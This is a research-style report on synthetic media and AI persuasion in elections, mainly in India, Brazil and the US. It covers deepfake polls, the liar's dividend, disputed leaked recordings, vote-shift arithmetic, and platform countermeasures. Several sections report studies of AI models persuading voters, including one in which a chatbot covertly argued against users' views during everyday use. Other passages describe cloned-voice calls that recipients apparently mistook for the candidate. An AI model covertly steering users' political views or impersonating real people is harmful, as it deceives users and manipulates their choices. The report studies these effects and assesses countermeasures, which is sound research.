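In August 2026, two months before Brazil's presidential election, only 21% of people polled by Quaest favoured the use of AI in campaigns, according to O Dia's *Maioria dos eleitores rejeita uso de IA em campanhas, aponta Quaest* (2026). Another firm, Indexa, asked voters about deepfakes in the months before the election. Fonseca (2026), in *92% dos eleitores rejeitam uso de deepfake contra adversários políticos*, reports that 92% would forbid a candidate to use a deepfake of an opponent. When the deepfake promoted the candidate's own campaign, 84% were still against it and 13% would allow it.

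On 25 July, shortly before the Indexa poll, the party of Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator running for president, played an AI video at its convention in which his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsed him. The avatar first said that it was an AI simulation. Jair Bolsonaro's lawyers later said that he had not authorised the use of his face and voice. The disapproval that Indexa measured did not visibly hurt Flávio, who was five points behind President Lula in the same poll, the smallest gap since May. This is a reason not to treat disapproval in a poll as a forecast of votes, though it does not show that the avatar helped him.

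*Mais de 58% dos brasileiros acreditam que IA vai influenciar voto* (Schelp, 2026) reported in September that more than 58% of Brazilians expected AI to influence voting. In an earlier Indexa poll, 72% said they could probably or certainly recognise a manipulated photo, recording or video of a candidate. If both polls are accurate, at least 30% of Brazilians held both views. Many of them presumably expected AI to fool other people, although AI can also influence votes without fooling anyone.

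DataSenado, the Brazilian Senate's survey office, which has no product to sell, found that 78% of Brazilians considered controlling false news on social media "very important" for a fair election. The question covered false news of every kind, so the result reflects concern about misinformation in general and does not show how much of that concern is about AI.

### Missed fakes and suspected real clips

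McAfee's survey asked about fakes that people had believed at first, so it missed anyone who still believed them. In the Jharkhand village, group members almost never corrected false messages, so someone there who believed a forged voice had little chance of learning the truth.

People probably mistake real recordings for fakes more often than the reverse, because they hear far more real ones. When Groh and colleagues played speeches to people who were not expecting fakes, listeners suspected 13% of the cloned audio and 8.6% of the real audio. At those rates, a voter who heard 99 real political recordings and one clone during a campaign would suspect eight or nine of the real ones and have about a one-in-eight chance of suspecting the clone. Nearly all the recordings she later described to a pollster as deepfakes would be real.

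Voters' confidence that they can spot a fake is a poor guide to whether they can. In McAfee's survey, 30% of Indians thought they could tell an AI voice note from a real one. In Indexa's, 72% of Brazilians thought they could recognize AI content, but that question also covered pictures and video. Neither survey tested whether respondents were right. Pollsters could better estimate how many people have come across a fake by asking about specific clips, including some that never existed. If 10% of people claimed to remember an invented clip, a 15% figure for a fake that did circulate would be weak evidence that 15% had come across it.

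### How doubt helps a politician

The term "liar's dividend" comes from the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who used it in 2019. A recording of a politician saying something damaging used to be close to proof. Once voters know that software can imitate anyone, the politician can say that the recording is fake, and some will think he may be right.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the dividend as a calculation about probability. A voter thinks that a share *p* of recordings like this one are synthetic. She, or the platform she uses, has a detector that catches a share *s* of synthetic recordings and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine ones. If the recording passes the check, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the doubt that remains:

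doubt = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Without a detector, *s* and *f* are both zero and the doubt is *p*. A voter who thinks that one leaked recording in ten is fake starts with 10% doubt. If a detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings then passes the clip, her doubt falls to 3.6%. A voter who thinks half of all leaked recordings are fake still has 25% doubt after the same check. Because *p* is what the voter believes, which may be far from the true share, a politician can benefit from deepfakes that people have only heard about.

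Politicians can also hint at doubts about a real recording or leave the claim that it is fake to their representatives, according to an essay from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute.

### Scandals in text and on video

The main test of the liar's dividend is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments on 15,287 Americans, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. They then saw one of several versions of the politician's reaction, all made up by the researchers. He either said nothing, stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, or blamed his opponents for spreading a fake. One experiment also tested an apology and a plain denial.

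The table gives the change in support for the politician in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 puts the average participant above about 58% of the comparison group.

| Response compared | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty, against silence | +0.17 | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents, against silence | +0.21 | No clear effect in 2021, +0.14 in 2022 |
| Stressing uncertainty, against an apology | +0.10 | Not tested |

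In the first experiment, 44% of participants who read about the scandal but saw no response from the politician said they would not support them. When the politician claimed the story was false, this fell to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed to the politician. In a further experiment by the same researchers, a fact-check could remove the politician's gain.

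These results are weaker evidence about AI than the term "liar's dividend" suggests. The reliable gains came from calling a written story false, which politicians did long before deepfakes. The claim did not clearly work better than a plain denial, since the difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. It mostly failed against video, where a politician would most need the excuse of AI. The design may have made it look weaker there, because the politician had to assert that somebody had made a deepfake, while the one in the text version only had to deny a report, and because some participants had seen the videos before.

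*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a large benefit to politicians from falsely claiming that a real video was fake. In early 2024, 182 people in a German sample, mostly students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

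An apology for being drunk at work confirms the worst interpretation of the clip, so much of that gap may reflect the harm done by confessing. Consistent with this, the researchers found that belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot establish that lying worked better than saying nothing. Still, viewers of one of the clips were, on average, undecided about whether it was manipulated even after reading the politician's apology for it.

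Neither team tested audio, the form most relevant to cloned voices. Denying a real voice note would probably work better than denying a real video, because a voice note shows no face. Shirin Anlen of Witness, who manages a network of experts that analyses suspicious clips, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that AI audio fakes seemed the easiest to make and the hardest to detect.

### The Thiagarajan recordings

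In April 2023, a year before India's general election, the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu, K. Annamalai, released a noisy 26-second recording. The speaker, who seemed to be Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister and a member of the DMK, accused people in the DMK of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the clip "machine-generated" and told people never to trust audio without a known source.

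On 25 April Annamalai released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, in which the speaker disparaged the DMK and praised the BJP. The next day Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" in a video message, as The South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023) reported. As evidence that such audio could be faked, he pointed to AI songs imitating Drake and The Weeknd and to the Tiwari videos of 2020, although a human impersonator voiced the Haryanvi one.

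For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), Witness arranged for three teams to examine both recordings.

| Team | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its software |
| University of Naples Federico II | Opening matched his voice, later part less so, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
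| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

The Naples team compared the clips with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches from YouTube. Reality Defender relied partly on what its analysts heard, including broken sentences and shifts of emotion that speech software then struggled to copy. DeepMedia argued that no text-to-speech system could produce English so well in that southern Indian accent. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but weakens as cloning improves, and a clip made in 2026 would need better evidence. The Naples team's comparison with known speeches depends less on the limits of current software.

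The second recording is therefore probably real, which would make Thiagarajan's denial of it false, though his denial of the first may have been true. The analysis he published covered only the first clip, where he could cite the noise as a reason for doubt. A politician who faces several recordings can use the least convincing one to cast doubt on the others.

Nobody seems to have surveyed voters in Tamil Nadu on whether they believed Palanivel Thiagarajan's claim that the recordings were fake, so it is unknown how much the claim helped him, if at all. It did not keep him in the finance ministry. Chief Minister Stalin moved him to information technology in May 2023.

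During the 2024 campaign, a video showed Dinesh Lal Yadav, a BJP member of parliament, blaming unemployment on population growth. BJP leaders called it a deepfake, but Logically Facts found that he had made the remark in an interview, according to Outlook India. The claim failed quickly because the full interview was public, whereas full recordings of leaked phone calls rarely are.

Courts can take years to assess a private recording. Tapes leaked in August 2024 seemed to implicate N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of Manipur, in ethnic violence that had killed more than 200 people. Outlook India's *Supreme Court* reports that a private laboratory found a 93% match with his voice, but a government forensic university found that the tapes had been edited and were unfit for voice comparison. The petitioners then said the university had received only selected clips. The Supreme Court ordered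 a new test in 2026, according to The Hitavada's *SC orders forensic test of audio clip linking ex-CM to Manipur violence*. The dispute was about editing, which a synthetic-speech detector may not catch.

By October 2026, claiming that a recording was made with AI had become a familiar response. After a clip alleged a payment of 5 billion rupees to Manoj Jarange, who campaigns for job and college quotas for the Maratha caste, the BJP accused an opposition leader, Sanjay Raut, of making it with AI (The New Indian Express, *BJP accuses Sanjay Raut of creating AI-generated audio clip on Jarange payout*, 2026). The accusation may be true, but it also names an enemy and a motive, as did the accusations that worked best in the American experiments.

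Such claims can also fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines the case of Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who dismissed a genuine leaked conversation as AI in July 2023. Two of 105 popular comments on his statement accepted his claim. Many commenters thought the software of the time could not have produced the overlapping voices and inside jokes, and others said they had never trusted him. Comments on X are a poor sample of public opinion, but these suggest that a denial needs some existing goodwill to work.

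### Whether alarm lowers trust in real recordings

Journalists, officials and companies that sell detectors have warned the public about deepfakes. Critics argue that these warnings do harm because they raise voters' estimate of how common fakes are while the true share stays low. A higher estimate means a higher *p* in the formula above, which helps any politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

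The most direct evidence comes from a warning that Groh and colleagues tested, which raised suspicion of fake speeches by 7.4 percentage points and of real ones by 6.3. In a realistic mix of 10,000 recordings, 100 of them fake, such a warning would lead listeners to suspect about seven more fakes and about 620 more real recordings. The two increases would be equal in number only if about 46% of the recordings were fake. Believing a forged confession may do more harm than doubting a real speech, so the warning could be worthwhile when the share of fakes is lower than that, but hardly when it is 1%.

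Grohmann and colleagues cite other studies in which warnings about misinformation made accurate news seem less credible. Players of Müller and Choong's listening game grew more distrustful of real speech, which fits this pattern, but they could have become suspicious simply because the fakes improved, without any influence from the news.

The evidence for a wider loss of trust is much thinner. Schiff and colleagues found that a politician's false claim did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no such claim trusted the media, which left little room for a fall. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect on media trust either. Participants who thought the genuine video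 was manipulated trusted the media less, but the link was weak, explaining about 4% of the variation. It may also run the other way, with people who already distrust journalists being quicker to call a video fake.

All of these experiments exposed participants only once, while alarm in real life builds up over years. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first of Schiff and colleagues' experiments to 8% in the late 2022 repeat, when blaming opponents began to work against video. The researchers suggest growing familiarity as one possible reason. But the repeat also took place just after an election and used participants from a different survey company, and either could explain the change instead.

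There is almost no evidence from India on whether warnings about deepfakes make people doubt real recordings. Neyazi and colleagues measured whether reading about deepfakes polarised voters, not whether it caused such doubt. On present evidence, a warning makes people more suspicious of genuine clips by several percentage points soon after they see it, but nobody has shown that this effect lasts or changes votes.

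## From exposure to votes: how large an effect could be

Nobody has measured the effect of a cloned voice on an election result, but it is possible to calculate how large the effect could have been. The calculation depends on exposure and persuasion, which are both uncertain for India, so the answer is a range.

### Multiplying exposure by persuasion

change in vote share = share of voters exposed × average persuasion effect among them

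Suppose a forged recording reaches 10% of the voters in a seat and makes them, on average, 2 percentage points less likely to vote for the candidate it attacks. Her vote share falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. If the voters she loses switch to her main rival, his share rises by 0.2 points, so the margin between them moves by 0.4 points. If they stay at home, he gains no votes and the margin moves by only about 0.2 points.

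In 2024, voters cast 646.4 million votes in 542 contested seats, or about 1.19 million per seat. A shift of 0.4 points in an average seat is about 4,800 votes. The table gives the shift for other values, assuming that every persuaded voter switches sides. Its first two effects come from field experiments on American campaigns, and the last two are typical of AI conversations in surveys.

| Persuasion effect (points) | 1% of voters exposed | 10% exposed | 50% exposed |
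|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 30 votes | 310 | 1,550 |
| 0.55 | 130 | 1,310 | 6,560 |
| 2 | 480 | 4,770 | 23,900 |
| 8 | 1,910 | 19,100 | 95,400 |

The fake endorsements by Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh had about half a million views in a week. If every view had come from a different voter and the clips had a 2-point effect, they would have moved the margin in an average seat by about 37 votes. Copies on WhatsApp would add to that, but nobody knows how many there were.

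The formula also assumes that the effect lasts until polling day and that nothing offsets it. In 2024 the film-star clips helped Congress while the fake Kamal Nath recording hurt it, so some of the effects would have cancelled out.

### The closest seats of 2024

The Election Commission of India sorts the 542 contested seats by winning margin.

| Margin no larger than | Seats |
|---|---|
| 1,000 votes | 2 |
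| 2,000 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 21 |
| 20,000 | 39 |
| 50,000 | 115 |
| 100,000 | 232 |

If 10% of voters were exposed and the effect was 2 points, the resulting shift of about 4,800 votes could have changed the winner in at most 16 seats. This count excludes Lakshadweep, the seventeenth seat decided by 5,000 votes or fewer, because it has fewer than 58,000 electors and a 0.4-point shift there is worth at most about 230 votes. To change all 16 results, the clips would have had to favour the runner-up in every one of those seats.

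After the count, social media users claimed that the BJP had won 100 seats by fewer than 1,000 votes each. Factly's *The lowest victory margin for a BJP candidate* found that the party's narrowest win was by 1,587 votes, in Jajpur, Odisha, and that only seven of its 240 wins were by fewer than 5,000. EastMojo's *No BJP didnt win 100 Lok Sabha seats* (2024) gives the same margin for Jajpur, where the BJP candidate won 534,239 votes and the runner-up 532,652.

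If 794 people had switched from the winner to the runner-up, the result would have been reversed. With a 2-point effect, a clip would have had to reach about 40,000 voters, less than 4% of those who voted for either candidate. If a clip persuaded only one voter in 800, which is the best guess from field experiments, it would have had to reach about 635,000 of those voters, or 60%.

A few seats were closer still. ThePrint (2024) reports margins of 684 votes in Attingal, Kerala, and 48 in Mumbai North West, where 25 people changing sides would have changed the result. But with a margin that small, almost anything that moved 25 people, not only synthetic media, could be said to have decided the seat.

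Changing the government would have been much harder. The BJP-led alliance won 293 seats and needed 272 for a majority. Newslaundry's *114 cliffhanger contests* (2024) counted nine seats that the alliance won by fewer than 10,000 votes. Losing all nine would have left it with 284.

At the high end of the range, an 8-point effect on half of all voters would move margins by 8 points. NDTV's *Only 5 BJP MPs Achieve Over 50% Victory Margin* reports an analysis by the Association for Democratic Reforms in which 253 winners had margins under 10%. Whether synthetic media could decide a national election therefore depends mostly on whether effects and exposure that large are realistic.

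### Campaign contact in real elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and ran nine more with an organisation that canvasses door to door. In most of these experiments, a real campaign contacted a random selection of voters, and researchers later compared them with voters it had not contacted. Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800, and one in 175 at the top of the interval. Precinct-level experiments, which use actual vote counts instead of survey answers, gave an average of −0.02 points.

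Earlier contact seemed to work better. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.1 points, although the interval just included zero. The effect had faded in the studies that measured it again later.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks voters have heard the arguments they care about and can infer most of the rest from the party label. Campaigns had larger effects on ballot measures (3.2 points on average), which carry no party label. The same explanation may apply in India, where voting machines display a party symbol next to each candidate's name, but the experiments were all American.

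Two of the general-election results stand out, and both bear on cloned voices. In one study, candidates knocked on doors themselves and gained about 21 points among the people they met, with an interval from 0.3 to 41. A personal call in a candidate's cloned voice is an attempt to imitate such a visit cheaply. In the other, a campaign surveyed voters to find the persuadable ones and then sent them mail, which had an effect of 3.9 points. Kalla and Broockman think this strategy works when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position that voters have not heard about. A forger can invent such a position, as whoever made the Kamal Nath recording did. But the campaign found its persuadable voters through a survey that most people never answered, whereas a clip on WhatsApp goes to everyone in the group.

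### AI conversations in surveys and in ordinary use

Conversations with AI have much larger effects in surveys. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people exchange text messages with a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. They then asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day.

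| Election and candidate | Gain over people whose AI argued for the rival (points) |
|---|---|
| United States, Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures measure the gap between two groups that AI had pushed in opposite directions, so they overstate the effect of a single persuader. Compared with participants' answers before the conversation, support rose by 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The rise for Poilievre was only 2.5 points when the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence.

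The participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such effects hold outside a survey in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states and paid them to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

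Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote on a ballot proposal. On that measure, the effect was 1 point for covert persuasion (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation.

Exposure explains part of the gap. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app to raise the figure to 60%. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two, as in the formula above, gives 0.035, almost exactly the effect on the whole group.

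Weaker persuasion accounts for the rest of the gap, since 0.068 is still only about a fifth of 0.36. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open one. The third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

Opinions on basic income are also easier to change than votes, because few Americans hold firm views on the policy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The 2-point row of the table is therefore probably too high for messages people encounter in everyday life, and the 8-point row describes an effect seen only in paid surveys.

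### What this implies for cloned-voice calls

The closest field evidence on recorded calls is an experiment in an American primary, which Kalla and Broockman include. Recorded calls from credible sources had an effect of 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6. Kalla and Broockman's four estimates for phone calls in general elections are too imprecise to use because each has a margin of error of at least ten points.

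The 0.4 figure allows an estimate of the effect of the largest campaign that a supplier described. iToConnect said it made 25 million AI calls in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, which have 42 seats between them. At the national average of 1.8 million electors per seat, that is about one call for every three electors. If each call had reached a different person and persuaded at the rate of the American recordings, the margin would have moved by about 0.26 points, or 3,200 votes. The BJP won the closest contest in the two states, Mahbubnagar, by 4,500 votes. At the top of the interval, the shift would be about 12,500 votes, enough to change that result. Real effects would have been smaller, because many people don't answer and the firm's clients were competing with one another.

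Two-way agents could do better, because conversation is where AI has been most persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models moved Britons' views on policy questions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

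A phone call imposes a similar limit. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take two minutes to read aloud, and few people would listen to the end. A voice agent would therefore lose most of AI's advantage over a skilled human caller. It would still be cheap, and the limited AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points compared with a neutral chat. But that result came from typed exchanges about policy with paid participants.

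Persuading people to act may work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, signing rose by 19.7 points compared with a neutral conversation. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that in the United States, talking to an AI that favoured their own candidate made supporters who were unsure about voting 4 to 5 points more likely to say they would vote. A party might therefore gain more from cloned calls that get its own supporters to the polls than from calls to its opponents, even though each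 convert adds two votes to the margin and each extra supporter adds only one. However, voting can take much longer than signing a petition, so the effect on turnout may be smaller.

Calls can also put voters off. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) had 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain read about a campaign in which either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI version about 0.6 points less acceptable and the organisation behind it about half a point worse. They were just as willing to take part with either.

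The penalty would matter most where campaigns have to disclose their use of AI. Participants knew they would be dealing with a machine, but some people who got iToConnect's calls apparently believed the candidate had called them. For those voters, the penalty would apply only if they found out. In the chatbot experiment, even covert persuasion made users see the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Nobody has tested whether Indian voters who learn that a friendly call was synthetic feel cheated, or whether that feeling would hurt the candidate more than the call helped.

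None of these experiments used a voice that participants knew. A familiar voice might hold a listener's attention longer than text or a stranger's voice, which would raise both inputs to the formula. A stilted voice would lower both.

### Why nobody has measured an effect on a result

An effect can be large enough to decide a close seat and still be far too small to detect. To compare two groups of voters, one exposed to a clip and one not, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

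n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the share voting for the candidate and *d* is the effect, both as fractions. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. With *p* at 0.5, a 2-point effect (*d* = 0.02) requires 9,800 people per group. An effect of 0.2 points requires 980,000, because an effect one-tenth the size needs a sample a hundred times larger. The two groups together would outnumber the people who voted in an average Indian seat.

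In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 2,566 people completed the final survey, and the estimated covert effect on the ballot question had a standard error of 1.36 points. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 points would need a standard error of about 0.07, and therefore roughly 930,000 people.

Ordinary opinion polls are much less sensitive. Two polls of 1,000 people, one before a clip appears and one after, can reliably detect only a change of about six points or more. In Slovakia, the fake Šimečka call would have had to take about 2.5 points from his party to decide first place by itself. To detect a change that small, pollsters would have needed nearly 4,000 interviews before the clip appeared and nearly 4,000 more in the two days left before the vote.

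Election results have no sampling error, but nobody can observe the same election without the clip. A party's vote share in one seat often changes by several points between elections for ordinary reasons, so a 0.2-point shift caused by the clip would be indistinguishable from those changes.

### Designs that could find an effect

The most promising approach is to randomise which polling stations get cloned-voice calls and compare their official results. The number of stations then matters more than the number of voters. If a party's share at each station typically differs by 5 points from what the previous election would predict, using that figure instead of the individual variation in the formula gives about 9,800 stations per group to detect an effect of 0.2 points. India has more than a million stations with an average of about 930 electors each, so the party would have to call about nine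 million people. If iToConnect really made 25 million calls, it made more than enough to run this experiment.

The 5-point figure is an assumption, and the true figure could be larger. Voters at neighbouring stations also talk to each other, which would make the stations harder to compare. Parties have little reason to publish the answer, since a party that learned its calls were useless could stop making them and keep quiet while its rivals went on paying for theirs. But the design has worked elsewhere. In an American experiment that randomised precincts, mail about ballot measures had effects of around 2 points, with a margin of error of about one point.

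Forgeries are harder to study, because no researcher could ethically spread a fake confession before a real vote. But when a damaging fake is already circulating, fact-checkers could send a rebuttal to a random half of the people on a list and survey everyone afterwards. The difference between the two halves would show how much damage the rebuttal undid, which is a minimum estimate of the damage the fake had done. The sample would still have to be in the thousands, and the surveys would have to be ready before anyone knew what the fake would be.

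A cheaper step is to measure exposure properly. For phone calls, the companies that place them already know how many people answered and how long they stayed on the line.

### Whether the fears are overblown

Simon and Altay say the fears are overblown, and the field evidence mostly supports them. Besides pointing to the shortage of attention, they argue that misinformation spreads because people want it. The people who consume most of it look for claims that suit their views, and there is already more than enough for them. A more realistic fake adds little when a crude one works, as the edited Amit Shah speech did. They also doubt that AI can make personalised messages much more persuasive than generic ones.

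Their argument is weakest on sources. They write that AI can improve a message's quality but can do little to make people trust its source, so a poor video from the BBC will have more effect than a polished one from an unknown account. This describes AI text and images well, but a cloned voice relies on the trust that people place in the person it imitates. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate, which might describe a local contest in a language that national newsrooms and fact-checkers barely cover.

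The first argument for greater concern is that some seats are close. Velez and colleagues found only a tiny effect, but they note that effects of that size could matter in a close election. Five Indian seats had margins under 2,000 votes, and the calculation can't rule out that a clip or a calling campaign tipped one of them. But nobody could have known in advance which five, so a forger would have had to target far more seats, most of them without changing the result.

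The case that last-minute clips affect votes is stronger, since their effect has little time to fade. But Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact close to an election usually has no effect, even at first. They explain that such messages repeat what voters have already heard. This explanation does not apply to a forged confession, which would be new to voters. The chatbot experiment also offers weak evidence that timing matters. People who had an opportunity for a conversation about basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey moved by 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average, but this group was not random, and the researchers warn against treating the difference as causal.

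The effect of better tools is the most uncertain part of the argument. David Rand, a senior author of the study by Lin and colleagues, told Scientific American that the results go against the prevailing belief that political views are extremely hard to change. If voice agents could hold ordinary voters in ten-minute conversations, the larger effects in the table would become plausible. At present, the obstacle is getting people to stay on the line. The petition researchers, who recorded some of the largest effects, also thought such engagement would be hard to achieve outside a paid survey. Improved voices might make it easier, and any change would appear in the suppliers' call logs before it appeared in an election result.

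## Limits on forwarding, fact-checking lines, labels and removal

Platforms and election authorities have tried several ways to keep synthetic clips from influencing votes. WhatsApp slows forwarding, fact-checkers run tip lines for suspicious messages, social networks label AI-made posts, and courts and election commissions order removals. Researchers have tested how some of these measures affect spread and how others affect belief, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them affects votes.

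### Forwarding limits

A limit on forwarding works on encrypted messages in any language, because nobody has to judge whether a message is true. WhatsApp users could once forward a message to 256 chats at a time. In 2018, after rumours on the app had led to lynchings in India, the company cut this to 20 chats worldwide and five in India. In January 2019 it extended the limit of five to every country, and it later said the change had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. In April 2020 it limited messages marked "Forwarded many times" to one chat at a time, and within weeks it reported that forwarding of these messages had fallen by 70%.

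Both figures are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, and the second change came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when messaging habits were changing anyway. The 70% also covers only messages that carry the mark, so if users copied a message and posted it as new, the company would record a fall in forwarding even though the same text had reached the same people. Such copying may be common, since duplicated content in Brazilian political groups often lacked the mark.

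The independent evidence on spread comes from a simulation. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* mapped public political groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia, linked any two that shared a member, and applied a model of infectious disease. In the simulation, one randomly chosen user sends a false message to a limited number of groups, exposing everyone in them. Each exposed person has a fixed chance of forwarding it under the same limit, and the process repeats.

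Lower forwarding limits slowed a message's spread by a factor of at least ten, and by up to a hundred when the researchers compared a limit of five with the original 256. A sufficiently viral message still reached nearly everyone in the network, but the delay is useful because people lose interest in most messages. With a limit of five, a message that circulated for 100 steps of the simulation reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 steps reached almost all of them. At around 50 steps, many people had seen the message but few had forwarded it, so the researchers suggested that WhatsApp could switch off forwarding for a suspect message at that point.

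They also ran a version in real time, using the gaps between actual postings of the same image. In India, the message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes. It spread that fast partly because of what looked like automated posting in the Indian groups, where more than half of the repeat postings came within ten minutes of the previous one.

The simulation models an unusual message, since about 80% of the real images in these groups appeared only once. It also assumes that every member sees every post, and it predates the limit of one chat for marked messages. Under that limit, sending a marked message to 100 groups takes 100 separate forwards, compared with 20 for an unmarked one. This is inconvenient for an ordinary user, but a party worker who runs 400 groups can post the clip to them as a new message, which the limit doesn't apply to.

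Neither the company nor the simulation measured belief. In the experiments where people avoided WhatsApp media for several weeks around an election, they saw much less misinformation, but their political attitudes stayed the same. A forwarding limit changes what people receive less than avoiding media does, so it probably has little effect on attitudes.

### Tiplines

A tipline can collect encrypted messages for fact-checking because recipients choose to send them in. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, studied one that PROTO, an Indian research organisation, ran on WhatsApp from March to June 2019, around the general election. They matched the 157,995 messages it received against images and texts from more than 5,000 public political groups over the same four months.

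The tipline received 67% of the images that people had posted more than 100 times in the public groups, and 23% of the texts posted that often. Published fact-checks matched only 12 of 119 popular texts. Fact-checkers usually look for claims on open networks such as Facebook, where much of what spreads on WhatsApp never appears.

About half of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups reached the groups first. But among the most-shared tenth, about 80% reached the tipline first, probably because they had already been circulating in private chats.

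Early tips give fact-checkers only a limited advantage. Kazemi and colleagues found that 39% of the image postings and 32% of the text postings in the public groups came after somebody had sent the item to the tipline. An instant fact-check could have prevented at most those postings, and only if everyone had seen it and acted on it. Real checks take time, and for a typical claim, half of the tips arrived within five hours.

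The study measured how well a tipline finds content. PROTO had promised to answer only some of the messages, and Kazemi and colleagues had no data on the answers, so they could not tell whether anyone changed their mind or passed a correction on to a group. The best evidence that fact-checks change beliefs comes from the trials in which people received them regularly over a long period and the experiment in which members of a chat corrected each other.

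The results are also a poor guide to cloned voices in regional languages. Kazemi and colleagues analysed texts, images and links but no audio. Hindi and English made up 82% of the distinct messages with a checkable claim, while Marathi, Telugu and Tamil accounted for about 2% each. PROTO had advertised mainly in Hindi and English. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepted audio in 2024, but nobody has compared what it received with what was circulating in groups.

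Getting a fact-check to the people who need it is harder than finding the claim. Garimella told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that fact-checkers had already examined 40% of viral content, often many times, without stopping its spread. He probably meant false viral content, because in the Jharkhand village fact-checkers had debunked 38% of the false viral messages but only a tenth of all viral messages.

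Kazemi and colleagues suggest a way to deliver fact-checks without breaking encryption. Each phone would store a list of digital fingerprints of debunked items and compare incoming messages with it. They estimate that this could flag up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups, if fact-checkers worked quickly and chose the right items. Like the image matching of 2019, it would miss a newly made voice clone.

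### What a label changes

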